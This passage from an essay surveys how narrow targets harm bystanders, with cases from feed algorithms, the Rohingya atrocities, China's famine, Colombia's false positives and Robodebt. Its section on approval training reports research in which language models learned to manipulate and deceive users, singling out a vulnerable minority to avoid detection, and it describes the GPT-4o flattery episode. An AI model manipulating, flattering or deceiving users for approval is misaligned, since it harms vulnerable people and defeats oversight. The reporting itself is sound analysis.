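During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to test whether Facebook and Instagram feeds had lasting effects on users. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a sample of users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, so ranking evidently holds people's attention. But their opinions on issues, feelings about the other party and political knowledge did not change significantly over three months. In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded sources and also found no measurable effect on polarisation.

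Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did find an effect in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published the study in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their X feeds without X's involvement. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and marked those with at least four. After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved marked posts down the feed for some people and added them higher up for others for a week. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

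Participants rated the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.48 degrees cooler. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to roughly three years of change in American attitudes. The estimates are imprecise. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 and from −4.79 to −0.17, so the true effects could be close to zero or about twice the estimates. People also reported more anger and sadness while reading the more hostile feed, but this had faded by the time they took the survey after the experiment.

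The results differ partly because the teams changed different things. In the Meta experiment, the chronological feed removed the ranking but also showed people more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. These changes could have offset one another. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they suspected of doing harm, chose people who already saw a fair amount of politics, and asked about their feelings the day after the treatment ended. An effect seen after a week may not last through three months of an election campaign.

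Another possibility is that the ranking had already changed users' behaviour before the Meta experiments began. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports on a study that Philine Widmer of the Paris School of Economics and her co-authors ran without any technology company's involvement. They suspected that earlier experiments had found nothing because first exposure to an algorithm permanently changes how people behave. The user in the worked example would likewise keep clicking on 80 per cent of items after the push ended.

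Experiments on individuals also don't measure how ranking affects everyone else. If angry posts reach more people, politicians and newspapers have a reason to write angrier ones, and a volunteer with a chronological feed will read those too. Milli and colleagues point out that the Meta experiments could not measure this. The true effect of ranking could therefore be larger than any of these studies suggest, but nobody has shown that it is.

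The longest of the experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of what a remedy could achieve. It assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, on three platforms at once, for six months around the 2024 election. The alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by only 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being or support for political violence, and people who used them reported more bad experiences on social media. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X.

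If better rankings make so little difference to time spent, platforms have less excuse not to use them. Piccardi and colleagues similarly found no significant change in engagement when they moved hostile posts, and hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones. The hostility may therefore be a side effect of promoting politics, which does attract engagement, rather than something that raises engagement itself. But with 1,256 participants, they could easily have missed a difference that matters to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

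None of these experiments tests the worked example directly. They measure political feelings and don't show whether any commercial system has learned to change people's tastes because doing so gains clicks later.

### Facebook and the killing of the Rohingya

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against villages of the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018) called an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative, and reported that nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh. It recommended that prosecutors investigate senior generals for genocide.

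The soldiers who did this and the commanders who sent them had hostile goals, as did many of the people who had helped turn opinion against the Rohingya online. Nationalist monks preached against Muslims to large audiences on Facebook, and the *New York Times* reported in 2018 that military personnel had run popular pages under false identities to spread hatred of the Rohingya.

Facebook's ranking system promoted posts that it predicted people would react to, and it counted a furious comment as engagement whether the target was a football referee or an ethnic minority. The system used Facebook's users in Myanmar as levers to raise engagement. It had no goal concerning the Rohingya. As victims of the violence, they were bystanders whose suffering neither raised nor lowered its score.

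Facebook had information that its software lacked. *The Social Atrocity* (Amnesty International, 2022) describes repeated warnings from activists in the years before 2017, and notes that in mid-2014 Facebook had a single Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar. In November 2018, Facebook conceded that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. It could foresee that hatred would spread, so "accident" is the wrong word, but that doesn't mean it could foresee a campaign on the scale of 2017.

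How much Facebook contributed is far harder to establish. The UN mission called it a useful instrument for those who wanted to spread hate, in a country where most users regarded Facebook as the internet. It described the company's response as "slow and ineffective", but did not determine how far posts had led to violence and asked for an independent and thorough examination. Amnesty went further, concluding that Facebook's algorithms had "proactively amplified" incitement and that the company had substantially contributed to the atrocities.

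Amnesty drew partly on internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had disclosed. According to one of them, over 70 per cent of the views of a video by a leading anti-Muslim monk came from Facebook's suggestions of what to watch next. This is direct evidence that Facebook recommended the video, but it dates from 2020, three years after the massacres. Facebook's decision to favour "meaningful social interactions", which critics blame for rewarding outrage, dates from January 2018, so it cannot explain events in 2017 either.

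There is strong evidence that hatred of the Rohingya was widespread on Facebook, and reasonable evidence that the company's systems helped it spread. No experiment or comparison between districts shows how many people's minds the recommendations changed. The link between public opinion and the army's violence is the weakest part of the case, because an army acting on orders doesn't depend on public enthusiasm. Myanmar's army drove out about 200,000 Rohingya in 1978, long before Facebook existed. Propaganda may still have helped the army by leading local civilians to join in and making others less likely to object.

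### Training on approval

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among things that other people have written, a chatbot writes the message itself and can fit it to one reader. If developers train the chatbot on that reader's approval, it may learn to say whatever she will approve of.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users in settings modelled on practical uses. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

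A model trained to win approval can gain from manipulating a small, vulnerable minority if it can tell them apart from other users, even when manipulating everyone would sharply lower its approval. Suppose 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, and honest answers win approval 70 per cent of the time from everyone, while manipulative ones win it 95 per cent of the time from the vulnerable and 40 per cent from the rest. If the model manipulates all its users, its average approval falls to about 41 per cent. If it manipulates only the vulnerable, the average rises to 70.5 per cent. That gain is tiny, but other users' answers get no worse, so nothing in the objective counts against it.

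Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to catch. A random sample of 100 conversations, each with a different user, would contain about two with vulnerable people, and roughly one sample in eight would contain none. Williams and Carroll tried further safety training and a second model that filtered out bad answers during training. These safeguards helped in some settings, but in others they backfired and sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

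All of these users were simulated, and a model can learn tricks that work on a simulated user but would fail on a person. Still, the results show that a model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to pick out the vulnerable minority without being told to.

### Selling, campaigning and posting

Sellers and politicians who would rather not deceive people may still lose to rivals who do. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences in three contests. (Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, has become a nickname for competition that makes everyone give up something they value.) The more persuasive models also behaved worse:

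| Contest | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when El and Zou explicitly told the models to stay truthful. The audience's choices rewarded success rather than accuracy, much as the factory's goal of maximising output left out safety.

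The percentages are relative increases. The largest means that disinformation nearly tripled, which could be a rise from 1 post in 100 to nearly 3, or from 20 to nearly 60. Training might have made the models both more persuasive and more careless about facts, without the lies themselves winning customers. In that case, the carelessness could be corrected without losing sales. But if deception does bring in the extra 6.3 per cent, a firm that forbids it loses that revenue to its competitors, and only a rule that binds all of them would remove the pressure to deceive. El and Zou's figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Their audiences also had no way to sue, complain to a regulator or warn their friends.

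### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran most ChatGPT conversations, and the new version flattered people excessively. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and applauding a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) reported that, among other changes to a model, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It acknowledged that, to please people, the model had not only complimented them but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

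This is better evidence than a simulation, because real people supplied the ratings and nobody at OpenAI wanted to encourage anyone to give up their medicine. But it is not a clean test, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison that isolated the thumbs-up reward. The company also did not say how many people were harmed in those few days, and it may have had no way of knowing.

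Before release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, a problem the scores did not capture. The standard evaluations looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and none of the tests that could stop a release specifically measured flattery. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the good results, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI found the problem quickly because the model flattered almost everyone, and many of those people noticed and were annoyed. If it had flattered only the most susceptible 2 per cent of users, as the models in Williams and Carroll's simulation learned to do, the other 98 per cent would have seen no flattery to complain about.

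## How targets in states and armies have killed and ruined people

OpenAI learned within days that its model was flattering people, because users posted the evidence publicly. Governments mostly learn what their policies do from the officials who carry them out, and those officials may have good reason to keep quiet. An official who has promised a quantity of grain, enemy dead or recovered money gains by reporting that he met the target, but gains nothing by reporting the harm done to meet it.

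Suppose a minister sets a target but cannot visit every village to see how people are meeting it. He judges his officials by the figures they send him and promotes those with the best ones, so they come to see the people under them mainly as a source of figures. An official who reports that the target is impossible, or that a colleague's numbers are false, risks his career. The minister therefore hears that all is well, and keeps the target or raises it. All this can happen without the minister or his officials disliking the villagers.

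### What a forester's table left out

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that governments cannot act on the full detail of local life, so they replace it with surnames, maps, standard measures and tables that an official in the capital can read. He called this *legibility*. One of his main examples is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where the state wanted revenue from timber and foresters drew up tables of how much saleable wood a forest would yield. The tables left out the grazing, firewood and medicinal plants that villagers took from the same forest. Foresters then felled the old mixture of trees and planted spruce in rows to suit the tables. The first crop grew well, but later ones grew worse because the soil had deteriorated.

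Simple records do not cause such harm on their own, and Scott accepts that a state needs them to run a welfare system or contain an epidemic. He argues that the worst disasters happen when planners with great faith in their own scientific knowledge control a state that is willing to use force, and the population is too weak to resist. When a target seems to have caused harm, any of these conditions may be the cause instead. All of them were present in China in 1959.

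### Grain quotas in China's famine

By the late 1950s the Chinese government controlled all food production and distribution. It had banned private stores of grain, fed peasants in communal kitchens and stopped them from moving elsewhere. In 1958 it launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise rapidly. After each autumn harvest the government collected grain from the countryside to feed the cities, pay for imports and build up reserves. From 1959 to 1961, somewhere between 16.5 and 45 million people died, most of them in the villages that grew the food.

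In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) estimate that the 1959 harvest left the countryside about 2,329 calories per person per day after the government had taken its share. Allowing for the number of children and old people, the population needed about 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy child development. The official figures behind this estimate may be wrong, but for the average villager to starve, the government would have had to take three to four times as much grain as it recorded. So some places must have gone hungry while others had plenty.

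Meng and colleagues found that death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person, but only during the famine. They attribute this to how the government set its quotas. At the start of each year, it set how much grain each region had to deliver, aiming to take everything beyond what villagers needed for food and seed. Verifying a harvest could take more than a year, so officials based the quota on crops from two or more years earlier. Villages had to deliver that amount even if the new harvest was poor.

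Meng and colleagues illustrate the result with a country that has two farming regions, A and B, and a city. Each of the three needs 100 tons of food. In four years out of five, A grows 250 tons and B grows 170, but in the fifth both lose a fifth of their crop. The government plans for an average harvest and wants each place to have about 134 tons, so it takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B, whatever the harvest.

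| | Harvest | Quota | Left to eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, normal year | 250 | 106 | 144 |
| B, normal year | 170 | 29 | 141 |
| A, bad year | 200 | 106 | 94 |
| B, bad year | 136 | 29 | 107 |

In the bad year the country still has 336 tons, or 112 tons for each place if shared equally. But the city receives its usual amount, and A, the most fertile region, is 6 tons short. A loses more than B because a fifth of a large harvest is more grain than a fifth of a small one, and the quota doesn't change with either loss.

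Records from 19 provinces between 1954 and 1964 fit this pattern. Deaths rose with the gap between the harvest officials would have expected and the actual harvest. Using a model, Meng and colleagues estimate that with no gap in any province, the death rate would have been about 10.3 per thousand, close to the 10.7 of the three years before the famine. By their own rough calculation, the quota system accounts for between 32 and 43 per cent of the famine deaths, depending on which other factors they allow for.

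Officials falsified figures during the Great Leap Forward, so Meng and colleagues also estimated harvests from weather, land and rural population. They used the 1990 census to count the survivors from each birth year in 511 counties. Counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors among people born around the famine, a pattern that bad record-keeping alone is unlikely to explain.

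Measures that protect a target against cheating can also prevent officials from adjusting it when they should. Local leaders sometimes hid grain to protect their villages or enrich themselves, and sometimes exaggerated the harvest to win promotion. If the quota had followed each year's reports, every village would have had a reason to report a bad year. By fixing the quota in advance, the government reduced the incentive to lie, but it could no longer respond when a village truthfully reported that its crop had failed.

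The leadership made its ignorance of the harvests much worse. A political purge in 1957 removed many of the statisticians who could have projected the next harvests. Mao Zedong and his followers refused to believe reports of low production. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of famine at a party meeting in Lushan in July 1959, and is the only high-level leader known to have done so. Mao had him dismissed, and the government ignored his warning when it set that autumn's quotas. The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, drew down 30 million tons of reserves and began importing more than it exported.

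### Whether Mao wanted the peasants dead

There is little sign that Mao meant the peasants to starve. They were the party's main supporters, and in 1957 he had warned officials against repeating Stalin's mistake of taking too much grain. The quotas were supposed to leave rural workers strong enough to farm, but people grew less in 1960 because they were weak from hunger and had eaten their seed. A competent optimiser would not have destroyed its own workforce by mistake, as the state did. Better information might have prevented many of the deaths, but it would not have changed the priority that the government gave to cities and exports over villages.

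Hostility was much more common among lower-level officials. The historian Frank Dikötter estimates that at least 2.5 million of the victims were beaten or tortured to death. Officials ran campaigns against peasants who supposedly hid grain, so a village that said it had none left looked guilty of hoarding. Officials searched and threatened people to meet the quota, and the belief in hidden grain gave them an excuse to disregard what they found.

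The Soviet famine of 1932–33, which killed up to 6.5 million people, shows the risk of inferring motives from quotas. Like the Chinese famine, it followed heavy grain collection and was severe in very productive regions, as Meng and colleagues point out. But *The Political-Economic Causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33* (2021), by Andrei Markevich, Natalya Naumenko and Nancy Qian, who also studied the Chinese famine, found that places with more ethnic Ukrainians suffered higher mortality even when other conditions were similar, which they attribute to policy. A system of quotas can therefore discriminate against a particular people while looking like ordinary administration.

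Ideology is the main rival explanation for the famine deaths in China. Meng and colleagues measured how zealously provinces pursued the Great Leap, using indicators such as steel production, communal dining and the scale of the 1957 purge. Zeal explained very little of the difference in death rates between provinces, while food production per person explained much more. In another study, which they cite, James Kung and Shuo Chen attribute about 16 per cent of the deaths to political radicalism. But comparisons between provinces cannot show the effect of anything all the provinces shared, including a leader who did not want to hear that his campaign was failing. Ideology may also have helped cause the poor harvest and the state's decision to take so much of it.

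The economist Amartya Sen has argued that famines do not occur in functioning democracies with a free press, because newspapers expose hunger and voters punish governments that ignore it. China in 1959 fits his argument. But China kept its fixed quotas and still had no free press after the famine, and it had no further famine even when production per person fell by 5 to 10 per cent. By then the state was taking a much smaller share of the harvest, between 6 and 19 per cent over two decades, compared with a peak of almost 30 per cent. The extra food this left in the villages seems to have protected people even when information was passed on poorly. However, production per person never again fell as sharply as in 1959, when it dropped by 15 per cent.

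### Colombia's false positives

In Colombia, soldiers killed civilians to meet a target. Álvaro Uribe became president in 2002 after promising to defeat the left-wing guerrillas whom the state had been fighting for decades, and his army measured progress by the number of enemies it killed. Soldiers lured civilians to remote places or abducted them, shot them, put weapons beside the bodies and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these victims "false positives".

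The Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), the court investigating the killings, grew out of the 2016 peace agreement with the largest guerrilla group. JusticeInfo reported that the court had earlier counted 6,402 victims between 2002 and 2008. In April 2026 it gave a new total of 7,837 (Dorado Suaza, 2026, *Colombia’s JEP increases number of ‘false positive’ killings to 7,837*), and the court's president expects the number to rise further as soldiers confess to cases that nobody had investigated. The new total covers 1990 to 2016, so not all of the increase comes from newly discovered killings under Uribe. Uribe made this objection himself (Panza, 2026, *Expresidente Uribe reaccionó a 7.837 falsos positivos y arremetió contra Iván Cepeda*).

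The JEP (2025) examined 796 deaths that 19 military units on the Caribbean coast had reported as combat results between 2002 and 2008, and found that 604 of them, about 76 per cent, were illegal killings. A commander who judged those units by their reported results was therefore mostly rewarding illegal killings. The court charged 28 retired members of the army over these killings, including three generals and two brigadier generals.

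*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) describes a secret directive of November 2005 that offered money for killing or capturing members of illegal armed groups. The directive limited the number of rewards for guerrilla leaders but not for ordinary fighters. Operations needed no prior authorisation, and soldiers could justify a killing with intelligence they produced afterwards. The rewards were officially for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some collected them. Units also earned leave. One soldier told a UN investigator that a killing brought 15 days off, and that soldiers tried to earn time off before important holidays.

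Colonels had the most to gain. The army grew from about 160,000 soldiers to 430,000 within a decade and didn't have enough generals to lead its new brigades, so it put colonels in charge of many of them. Promotion to general was the hardest step in a colonel's career. One officer who confessed to 57 false positives said that his superior, also a colonel, set killing goals and wanted his brigade to top the national list. Those who missed their quota had to leave. When a general took over the brigade and began to investigate, its reported killings fell from 181 a year to 60.

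Acemoglu and colleagues model an officer who can put effort into fighting guerrillas or into killing civilians and passing them off as guerrillas. In the simplest version, where one kind of effort makes the other neither easier nor harder, his effort on killing civilians is

*a* = *π* × *s* × *α* / *c*

Here *s* is the reward for each reported kill, and *π* is how much the officer cares about it. *α* is the chance of passing off a dead civilian as a guerrilla, which is high where the courts are weak, and *c* is how quickly the task becomes burdensome to him. Because *s*, *π* and *α* are multiplied together, doubling the reward has twice the effect where a false report is twice as likely to succeed. If courts caught every false report, *α* would be zero and no reward would make the officer kill civilians. The victims' lives affect the result only if his conscience raises *c*.

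The timing fits the model. In data from a Jesuit research centre, false-positive incidents rose from 0.010 per municipality per year before 2003 to 0.132 between 2003 and 2008, then fell to 0.007. Incidents in which the army killed real rebels barely changed when the incentives came in, rising from 0.41 to 0.44, and the number of rebels killed fell. This suggests that the dead civilians were not accidental casualties of heavier fighting, which would be expected to increase both kinds of killing. False positives also rose more where more brigades were led by colonels and where the courts were weaker. Colonels' share of commands kept growing after 2008 while the killings almost stopped, so the larger rise under colonels was not simply because they are worse at controlling their troops.

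Acemoglu and colleagues do not claim to have proved causation, and the differences between places are modest. They calculate that putting generals in charge of every brigade would have reduced false positives by only about 6.5 per cent, and giving every municipality the best courts by about 10 per cent. These figures do not measure what would have happened without any rewards. The rise and fall in false positives over time, together with the soldiers' testimony, is stronger evidence of the rewards' effect. But the fall may have had more than one cause. After the press reported in 2008 that soldiers had murdered 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá, the government changed the rewards, dismissed senior officers and set up a special unit of prosecutors at about the same time.

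### A target that counted the dead

The soldiers usually had no quarrel with the people they killed. They chose petty criminals, homeless people and people with mental illnesses, who they knew were not guerrillas. In the terms used for the dam, the victims were inputs, used to produce a body with a gun beside it. The soldiers killed deliberately, to get money, leave or promotion. They may have picked these victims because nobody powerful would look for them, or because they thought such lives were worth little. Both are likely, and both would have made the killing easier.

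It is harder to say that the whole system lacked hostile goals, because the state wanted guerrillas dead, if only as a means of winning the war, and the army counted each death as a success. One soldier said a colonel told his men to talk to him about killings, and prosecutors later argued that senior officers had preferred deaths to captures or surrenders. A target for captured fighters could also have led to false reports, but innocent people seized to meet it might have lived to contest them.

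Colombia also had a long civil war, weak courts and some false positives before Uribe took office. ABColombia's *Macro Caso Case 03* reports that the JEP's ruling on one unit, the La Popa Battalion, covers 135 people killed from January 2002 onwards. Uribe became president only that August. The practice therefore existed before the incentives, which probably made it routine.

Acemoglu and colleagues cite accounts of the Vietnam War in which American officers set "production quotas" for enemy dead and soldiers counted any dead Vietnamese person as the enemy. In the Philippines, a police officer told Amnesty International that his unit was paid between 8,000 and 15,000 pesos for each person killed in an anti-drug operation, and nothing for an arrest.

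### How Robodebt turned half a year's wages into a debt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's welfare department demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who did not owe it. The scheme's official name changed several times, but Australians know it as Robodebt. It took place in a country without a civil war or a one-party state, and the department used no armed force.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office had records of earnings over a longer period. Robodebt's software divided the tax office's figure evenly among the fortnights and compared this average with what the person had reported when claiming benefits. If the average was higher, the software treated the difference as undeclared income.

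Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Australia's tax year runs from July to June, so the software averages her wages over all 26 fortnights and calculates that she earned A$1,000 in each, including those when she had no work.

If her benefit was A$500 a fortnight, and the rules reduced it by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she would have been entitled to only A$50 on an income of A$1,000. The government would therefore demand A$450 for each fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, although she owes nothing. The method works for someone with a steady wage but fails for casual and seasonal workers and anyone who loses a job, and these are many of the people who need benefits.

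The department often left recipients to disprove the debt, using payslips that might be years old. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’* counts A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The welfare agency took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of one of them, a mother in Melbourne, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). By early 2017 newspapers were reporting that the demands had driven young people to despair, and that one young man had killed himself.

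The government had proposed the scheme as a budget measure, so it was relying on the recovered money before anyone had checked whether the debts were real. In July 2023 Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), delivered a report with 57 recommendations. She called the scheme "crude and cruel", and in her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she remarked on how little interest anyone had shown in whether it was legal. By then the government had agreed to reduce the debts to zero and settle a class action, so the scheme had also failed financially.

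### Cheats, guerrillas and hoarders

The evidence suggests that Robodebt reflected a negative view of welfare recipients, not just indifference to them. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces a passage in which Holmes contrasts two views of welfare: that many citizens will need support at some time, and that recipients are a burden on the economy. She thought the scheme reflected the second. In December 2016 Alan Tudge, the minister responsible for the scheme, warned on television that the government would track down people who owed money and that some could go to prison.

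In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on six people whom Holmes had referred to it. Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that a senior official, Mark Withnell, engaged in corrupt conduct in 2015 by intentionally misleading Department of Social Services officers who were helping to prepare the proposal for cabinet. The commission made a similar finding against a second official, Serena Wilson. It cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had put the proposal forward as minister for social services. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports the commission's view that failings in the departments explained why Morrison had not realised that their advice was misleading.

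Deliberately misleading a colleague about a scheme is different from wanting its victims to suffer. But "the system did it" is a poor description, because at least one person knew enough to conceal something, and his deception denied others a chance to stop the scheme before it began.

In each of these countries, officials already wanted to catch or punish a particular group: hoarders in China, guerrillas in Colombia and welfare cheats in Australia. The targets rewarded them for finding members of that group without ensuring that they had found the right people. A peasant without grain could therefore count as a hoarder, a homeless man as a guerrilla and a worker between jobs as a welfare cheat. Hostility towards the supposed enemy also protected the figures from criticism, because anyone who objected seemed to be taking the enemy's side. These cases therefore support the claim that people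 can suffer terribly under a goal that is not aimed at them, but not the claim that hostility played no part.

Australia's free press and independent courts helped, but slowly. Reporters exposed the problem in 2016, and the government continued for almost three more years, stopping only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a court challenge. Still, the victims had recourse that Chinese villagers in 1959 lacked: they could sue, the government had to give up the debts, and a public inquiry named those responsible.

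### The target that ended smallpox

The campaign to eradicate smallpox had an ambitious target, pressure on officials and simplified records, and it saved millions of lives. It is a useful check on the other cases in this section, because cases chosen for ending in disaster can't show how often targets lead to disaster. When the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign in 1967, smallpox still infected at least 10 million people a year. The last person to catch it naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared it eradicated in 1980.

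The campaign ran into some of the same problems. Its earlier strategy was to vaccinate 80 per cent of the population, and vaccinators could raise their totals by revaccinating schoolchildren while missing people who were harder to reach. Local officials in India also concealed outbreaks to avoid blame. When teams began searching systematically in the autumn of 1973, they found thousands of unreported cases.

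The American epidemiologist Donald Henderson, who led the campaign, watched the number of cases more closely than the number of vaccinations. Workers went from house to house with pictures of the disease and vaccinated the people around each patient they found. They also paid rewards to people who reported a case, so people gained by reporting bad news, whereas Peng had lost his post for it. A district could not easily fake success, because a hidden outbreak would spread until somebody else noticed it. Independent commissions also continued to check for two years after the last known case.

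The number of smallpox cases was also much closer to what people cared about than a quota of grain or bodies. The campaign was trying to protect the people in its records, and success meant that nobody else would catch the disease.

The historian Paul Greenough has documented how vaccinators in the smallpox eradication campaign in South Asia in the mid-1970s broke into houses and held people down to vaccinate them. The target of zero cases gave no weight to consent, so anyone who refused was an obstacle. Most people would still judge the campaign an enormous success. It differed from the other cases in several ways at once, so we cannot tell which difference mattered most, but it shows that a narrow numerical target is not enough by itself to cause a disaster.

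### Organisations as a model for AI

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that technology executives who fear an AI that would destroy the world to meet its goal are describing their own companies. He said such an AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a goal still makes sense. The people who run a company have this ability, but Chiang thought that capitalism did not reward them for using it.

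Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, takes a less polemical view in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). He treats bureaucracies and markets as older kinds of artificial intelligence because they too reduce a complicated world to simplified information and act on it. If he is right, some of what people have learned about controlling bureaucracies and markets should also apply to machines. The smallpox campaign suggests rewarding people who report bad news and having someone independent check the results, and the Chinese famine suggests leaving people a margin in case the information is wrong.

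*Aligned with Whom?* (2022), by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, distinguishes an AI system that fails to do what its operator wants from one that does what its operator wants but harms other people. The distinction also applies to the historical cases. Colombia's false positives were a failure of the first kind, at least if the government wanted to defeat the guerrillas, because killing civilians brought it no closer to victory. The colonels were pursuing promotion, much as an AI system may learn to raise its reward without doing the task. The rubber companies in the Congo were closer to the second kind, since their agents delivered what the owners wanted and the villagers suffered for it. Better measurement would help with the first problem, but the second requires laws or some other way of making the operator take account of the people he harms.

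The analogy between these organisations and AI systems has serious limits. None of the organisations was a single optimiser with a fixed objective. The Chinese state ignored information that would have helped it, and Robodebt's software applied the same faulty calculation to everyone without planning anything. The cases are good evidence about what happens when people count for little in a system's measure of success, but weaker evidence about what a very capable system would do. Such a system might avoid these blunders, but it might also be much better at meeting a harmful target. Organisations also depend on people with motives, including fear, ambition and prejudice, that an AI system may not have.

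The people who carry out an organisation's orders can also slow it down. An army needs soldiers who will shoot, and some refuse, confess later or talk to a journalist. The Colombian directive on rewards became public because somebody leaked it. By early 2014, Acemoglu and colleagues note, prosecutors were investigating 4,262 members of the armed forces over false positives. Each was a potential witness, yet the killings had continued for years, so human staff are a safeguard, but not a very reliable one. An organisation that replaces them with software may lose even that safeguard. This partly happened with Robodebt, where software took over checks that staff had made by hand, and fewer people saw the individual files in which the mistake was obvious.

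## What social theory says about reasoning only about means

The German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, thought that modern administration owed much of its efficiency to keeping out officials' feelings, such as pity or dislike for the people whose files they handle. He and several later thinkers tried to explain how whole societies come to rely on *means-rationality*, which is reasoning about the most efficient way to reach a given end without considering whether to pursue that end. Their accounts help to explain why organisations keep narrow goals, which the theorems about optimisers assume. They are much less successful at explaining the Holocaust.

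### Weber on other people as means

In *Economy and Society*, Weber sorted social action into four types. People act traditionally when they follow habit, and affectually when emotion drives them. They act value-rationally (*wertrational*) when they do something for its own sake, because duty, honour or religion requires it, whatever the result. They act means-rationally (*zweckrational*) when they work out how to reach an end based on how they expect things and other people to behave.

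Weber's definition therefore includes other people, because the actor uses his expectations of their behaviour as "conditions" or "means" for his own ends. A shopkeeper does this when she hires an assistant because she expects a rush before Christmas, and the dam company did it when it predicted how voters would react to talk of blackouts. Weber did not mean this as a criticism. Most ordinary trade is means-rational, and both sides can gain from it. But the definition does not limit what an actor may do with other people.

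Weber's means-rational actor is more thoughtful than a single-minded maximiser, because he weighs side effects and compares his ends with each other. *Weber on social action, rationality, & political ethics* (Weintraub and Soares, 2005) quotes the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who wrote that such a person has several ends, "none of which is absolute". A value-rational actor tends to have one absolute end and will not compromise on it. However, his values also restrict the means he can use, so a strict pacifist cannot bomb an arms factory for the sake of peace.

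The paperclip maximiser is neither value-rational nor means-rational in Weber's sense. Like a value-rational actor, it never trades its one end for anything else, but it will use any means that work. A means-rational actor who found that his factory was poisoning a river would have to weigh the damage against everything else he wanted, while an optimiser whose objective does not include the river would have no such comparison to make. Weintraub and Soares think that Weber's scheme also fails to fit Leninist revolutionaries neatly, and they describe the revolutionaries' ethic as one of "absolute responsibility".

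Weber drew another distinction for whole economies and legal systems. An economy is *formally* rational to the extent that people run it by calculation, using prices and accounts. It is *substantively* rational to the extent that its results satisfy some ultimate value, such as feeding everyone. Elwell, in *The Irrationality Factor (Part 1)*, quotes Weber's warning that the idea of substantive rationality is "full of ambiguities", which is unsurprising given how many values people can choose from. Elwell treats formal and substantive rationality as other names for means-rational and value-rational action. Treating the two pairs as distinct is more accurate, because a system can be formally rational whatever the people in it are thinking.

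Grain merchants may keep flawless accounts while they ship food out of a hungry district because people elsewhere can pay more. Their trade is formally rational, but anyone who thinks the hungry should eat will judge it substantively irrational. Weber pointed out that firms respond only to demand from people with money to spend. He also wrote that capital accounting is most formally rational where owners dominate their workers, and he saw this as a flaw in the modern economy.

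### Officials without love or hatred

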